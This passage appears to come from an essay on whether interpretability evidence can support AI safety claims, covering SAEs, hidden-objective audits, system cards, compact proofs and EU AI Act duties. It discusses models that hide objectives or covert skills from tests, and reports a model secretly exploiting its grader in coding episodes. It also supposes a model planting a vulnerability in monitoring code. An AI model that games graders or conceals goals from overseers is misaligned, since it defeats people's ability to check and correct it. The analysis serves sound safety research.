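Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot provide this for hidden objectives or deception. They accept such tests for bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. But a model that hides an objective whenever it is being tested leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before testing, and q the probability that a model with one passes every test. If a model without one always passes, then after a clean record

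P(hidden objective) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If a model has a 5% probability of being unsafe before testing, and safe models always pass the tests while unsafe ones pass 10% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If unsafe models also always pass, the probability stays at 5% however many tests the model passes.

So the argument is decisive only if the model never reveals what it is hiding. Developers can try to show that q is low by testing how well the model can hide things. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report seems to take this route. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, the report's most important claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. However, tests of that ability are also partly behavioural, so a model skilled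 enough to hide an objective might also hide that skill from the tests.

The same formula applies to a search of the model's internals, with q as the probability that the search misses the objective. For SAEs, q could be high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features used to build an artificial dataset. If a search succeeded only when the right feature was among that 9%, q would be 91%, and a clean result would lower a 5% risk to 4.6%. In the artificial data that Gerasimov and colleagues used, however, SAEs recovered most of the known features almost perfectly. Recovery depends on how researchers construct the data, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real language model.

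The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained, the usual measure of what it misses, is a weak indicator of whether it has a feature for a rare concept. If a concept is active on one token in a million, and is as strong there as everything else in the activation combined, it accounts for about 0.0001% of the total variance. An SAE could therefore explain 99.99% of the variance and have no feature for that concept.

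Claims of absence also require keeping features that only one SAE has found, contrary to the usual advice to keep only those that recur in several, because a feature found once may be the one that matters. If each SAE had an independent 30% chance of containing a dangerous feature, nine SAEs would together have a 96% chance of containing it. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because all nine will miss a concept so rare that learning it wouldn't improve any SAE's training objective.

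Even a complete dictionary would leave two gaps. An SAE describes one layer, and the objective may be easier to see in another. A feature also shows up only when it is active, so the search may miss an objective that matters only in a situation the analyst never creates.

The best evidence that internal access can help comes from a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, in which several teams tried to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in both data access and tools, the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed. The audit also shows that teams can find a hidden objective when one exists. To support a claim of absence, researchers would have to repeat the exercise with many models, some without a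 hidden objective, and count how often a team misses a real one, which would give a direct estimate of q.

Seth and Sankarapu are sceptical of internal evidence too, since they think mechanistic interpretability, though necessary for these claims, is not yet mature enough to settle them. Barez and colleagues warn that relying on it risks false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding. Together, these criticisms imply that no one can currently verify to a high standard that a model has no hidden objective.

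As a modest remedy, Seth and Sankarapu want voluntary testing before release to include linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Probes and patching require the tester to have a particular objective or behaviour in mind. The comparisons do not, and they narrow the search to what training changed, so they are better suited to supporting a claim that an objective or behaviour is absent.

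### The units behind Anthropic's published assessments

According to its recent documents, Anthropic uses units of several sizes. In a February 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests), Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

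The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on internal evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, describes an SAE trained on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find the features that influenced the model's behavior. These features had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

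This approach suits questions about a particular episode. If a model bypasses a security control while its "avoiding suspicion" feature is active and influential, an innocent mistake becomes less likely. Nanda considers such questions tractable and gives the example of a model that puts a serious vulnerability into important monitoring code. Before anyone responds, its developer needs a rigorous account of whether the model was confused or did it deliberately. Features from one layer are much weaker evidence that something is absent from the whole model. This SAE was also trained on a snapshot taken during post-training, so someone would have to check that its features still fit the released version.

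Internal evidence has apparently also revealed things that the model's text did not. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic found hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes, and that in 6% the model was actively exploiting the grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in its output. These figures apply only to coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk, and the researchers already knew to look for this property.

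The overall conclusions are much broader than any of these findings. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview draws on how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and limits on abilities such as keeping secrets. All of this evidence concerns the whole model, while a learned feature represents one concept in one layer.

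In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change from the earlier, more favourable rating to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour. That earlier rating came from assessments made with access to the models' internals. The change suggests that the internal evidence did not give Anthropic enough confidence to keep the old rating. It does not prove that the evidence was wrong, since a model can cause incidents and still pose little risk of catastrophe.

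### The model behaves well for a reason that will last

Some safety claims are about inputs nobody has tested. A developer who claims a model will keep refusing dangerous requests must base that claim on the mechanism behind the refusals. A model that relies on keywords may fail to refuse a harmful request in unusual words, which a model that recognises harm should also refuse.

A claim that a model will refuse a request needs evidence about the whole path from recognition to refusal, because the model may fail to act on a concept detected in one layer. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on reasoning models in which a probe showed the intention to refuse dropping sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model produced its answer. "The model intends to refuse this request" was true at one point but was a poor prediction of the answer. Tracing the whole path usually requires finer units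 and the connections between them.

Compact proofs are the most demanding test of whether such an explanation is good enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 tiny transformers from different seeds, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to identify the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

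The models all learned the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the numbers are 50, 40, 40 and 40, practically all the attention goes to 50. If they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets only 3.4/6.4, or 53%, so mistakes are most likely when other numbers are close to the largest.

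There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long, and no one could do the same for a language model. A compact proof uses the explanation to replace most of the runs with a calculation that takes less compute. It assumes that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, and so gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

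| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing about the model's internals | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check simplified inputs | Three separate paths through the model | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check pairs of numbers | Structure within those paths | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Check pairs, with a cruder way of adding effects | Less of that structure | 34.9% | 2 million |

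The first row treats the whole model as one unit. The second separates the path that decides where the head attends, the path that decides what it copies, and the direct path from input to output. With this separation, checking the inputs with at most three different numbers is enough to cover all the others. The last two rows also use facts about what happens inside the paths, such as that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

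Finer accounts made the proof up to 67 million times shorter but weakened the guarantee. Their simplifications only approximately match the model, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

A more exact account of the model can recover some of the lost guarantee without extra computation, as the last two rows show. Suppose two parts of the model add to the right answer's lead, and both depend on the same number. They add 0 and 5 when the number is low, and 5 and 0 when it is high, so the lead is always 5. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + 0 and guarantees no lead, because it combines a low number for one part with a high number for the other. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by moving the predictable share of one part's effect into the other before taking the worst case. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, but it requires knowing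 which effects vary with which numbers.

Faithfulness also helped. Some proofs assume that a single direction accounts for all of the attention, and their guarantees tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to true. A 2025 follow-up by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who studied circuit discovery) found the clearest benefit of finer units. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of how small networks compute group operations gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

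The results also show that such a claim needs an explanation that stays stable across retraining. The explanation in words was the same for all 151 models, but the guarantee had to be calculated separately for each one. The guarantees had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the second row of the table and 3.3 in the third. If a developer fine-tunes a model, the old guarantee no longer applies, but rerunning a proof of 2 million operations takes little compute, provided that the explanation still fits.

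### Why the proofs do not yet reach language models

Larger models pose a problem that grows with depth. Each layer can amplify the errors it receives, and the explanation adds new ones:

εₗ ≤ K · εₗ₋₁ + δ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an error, and δ is the error the explanation adds at each layer. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound on the error after 12 layers is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error added at a single layer. In practice, most of the error probably cancels. A proof can use that only if the explanation shows why it cancels, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason.

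*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of learned features. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful limits for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Replacing the real activations with crosscoder reconstructions preserved more than 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

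Much of the error arises because features interact. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, and the neuron outputs zero for any negative input. Together they make the input −1, so the output is 0. Separately, they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, which total 2. An account that lists features one at a time is off by 2, even if every feature in it is correct.

The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions and kept only the most influential feature at each neuron for each token. In the model's second layer, this preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty roughly halved the reconstruction's quality in that layer. SAEs involve a similar trade-off, but here the analyst gives up some accuracy for units that can be understood one at a time. The most influential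 feature still differs between neurons and between tokens, so the result is not a short list that a person could read.

Gross and colleagues also suggested considering what is likely instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since made progress with this idea. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. The method tracks an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

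The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. A sample of a million inputs will probably miss an event that happens once in 100 million. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect. ARC hopes such estimates could eventually catch a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly on others. So far the method works only on networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the method does not track, and ARC expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. The method also produces estimates rather than proofs, so its results can be wrong.

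Researchers can prove narrower statements about explanations today. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits tolerate a few changes to the set of examples, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks circuits with provable guarantees about changes to the input and to the patched values. Because these guarantees are about the circuit, they would support a claim about lasting good behaviour only with a further argument that the circuit accounts for the behaviour and that nothing outside the circuit can override it.

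All of this also assumes that someone can define good behaviour exactly. Unlike "names the largest number", "refuses dangerous requests" has no exact definition, so even a perfect method would only prove something about a substitute, such as another model's classifications.

### How the system decides, for a regulator

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates several duties that involve explanation. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions of high-risk systems ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can correctly interpret its output. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce those risks. None of these articles specifies which unit an explanation should use. Seth and Sankarapu point out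 that Article 14 sets no threshold for faithfulness and no method for checking it. A saliency map might therefore satisfy Article 14's wording even if it barely depends on what the model has learned.

The right unit depends on who will use the explanation. Someone refused a loan can act on "your debt was too high for your income", because debt and income are facts about the application. A list of 200 edges, or the statement that late layers contributed most, would be useless to the applicant even if perfectly faithful. The official who oversees the system needs to know which kinds of application it handles badly. An authority that wants to know whether a general-purpose model conceals its objectives needs evidence about internal mechanisms, where income and debt have no counterpart.

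In each case, another analyst should be able to reach the same conclusion, as Mahale's criterion for filing a statement as evidence requires. If the bank retrains its model every month, two applicants with identical finances could get different explanations that are both faithful, so a regulator needs to know which version of the model each explanation describes.

There is a good argument for leaving detail out. Bloomfield (2026), writing in *Understanding* about critical systems in general, warns that safety cases can become documents that nobody understands. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Bloomfield argues that understanding often depends on simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose, and that full detail may obscure what matters. On this view, a coarse explanation can be better for a decision-maker, provided that someone has justified what it omits.

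In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the person responsible for a decision understands the safety case. She should be able to explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and should record what she does not understand. The researchers worked through the method for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

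Based on their list, an analyst could choose between units by giving overseers explanations of different granularity and asking them to predict the system's decisions on new cases. If overseers predict 90% of decisions correctly from a short account of the inputs and 70% from a detailed circuit, the short account is more useful for oversight. The new cases would have to include unusual ones, because a simplification that is accurate enough for ordinary applications may hide the failures the overseer is meant to catch.

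Regulators also need to be able to check the explanations they receive. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, agreements and other governance instruments with the access that independent testers usually have. They judge that the evidence accepted for Article 55 consists of behavioural tests and documentation, which outsiders can only partly verify. Probes and patching require access to a model's activations, and often its weights, which independent testers do not get under current rules. Until that changes, a regulator who receives an explanation based on heads or learned features has to trust the developer's choice of unit, settings and examples, which are the choices that most often changed the results of circuit studies.
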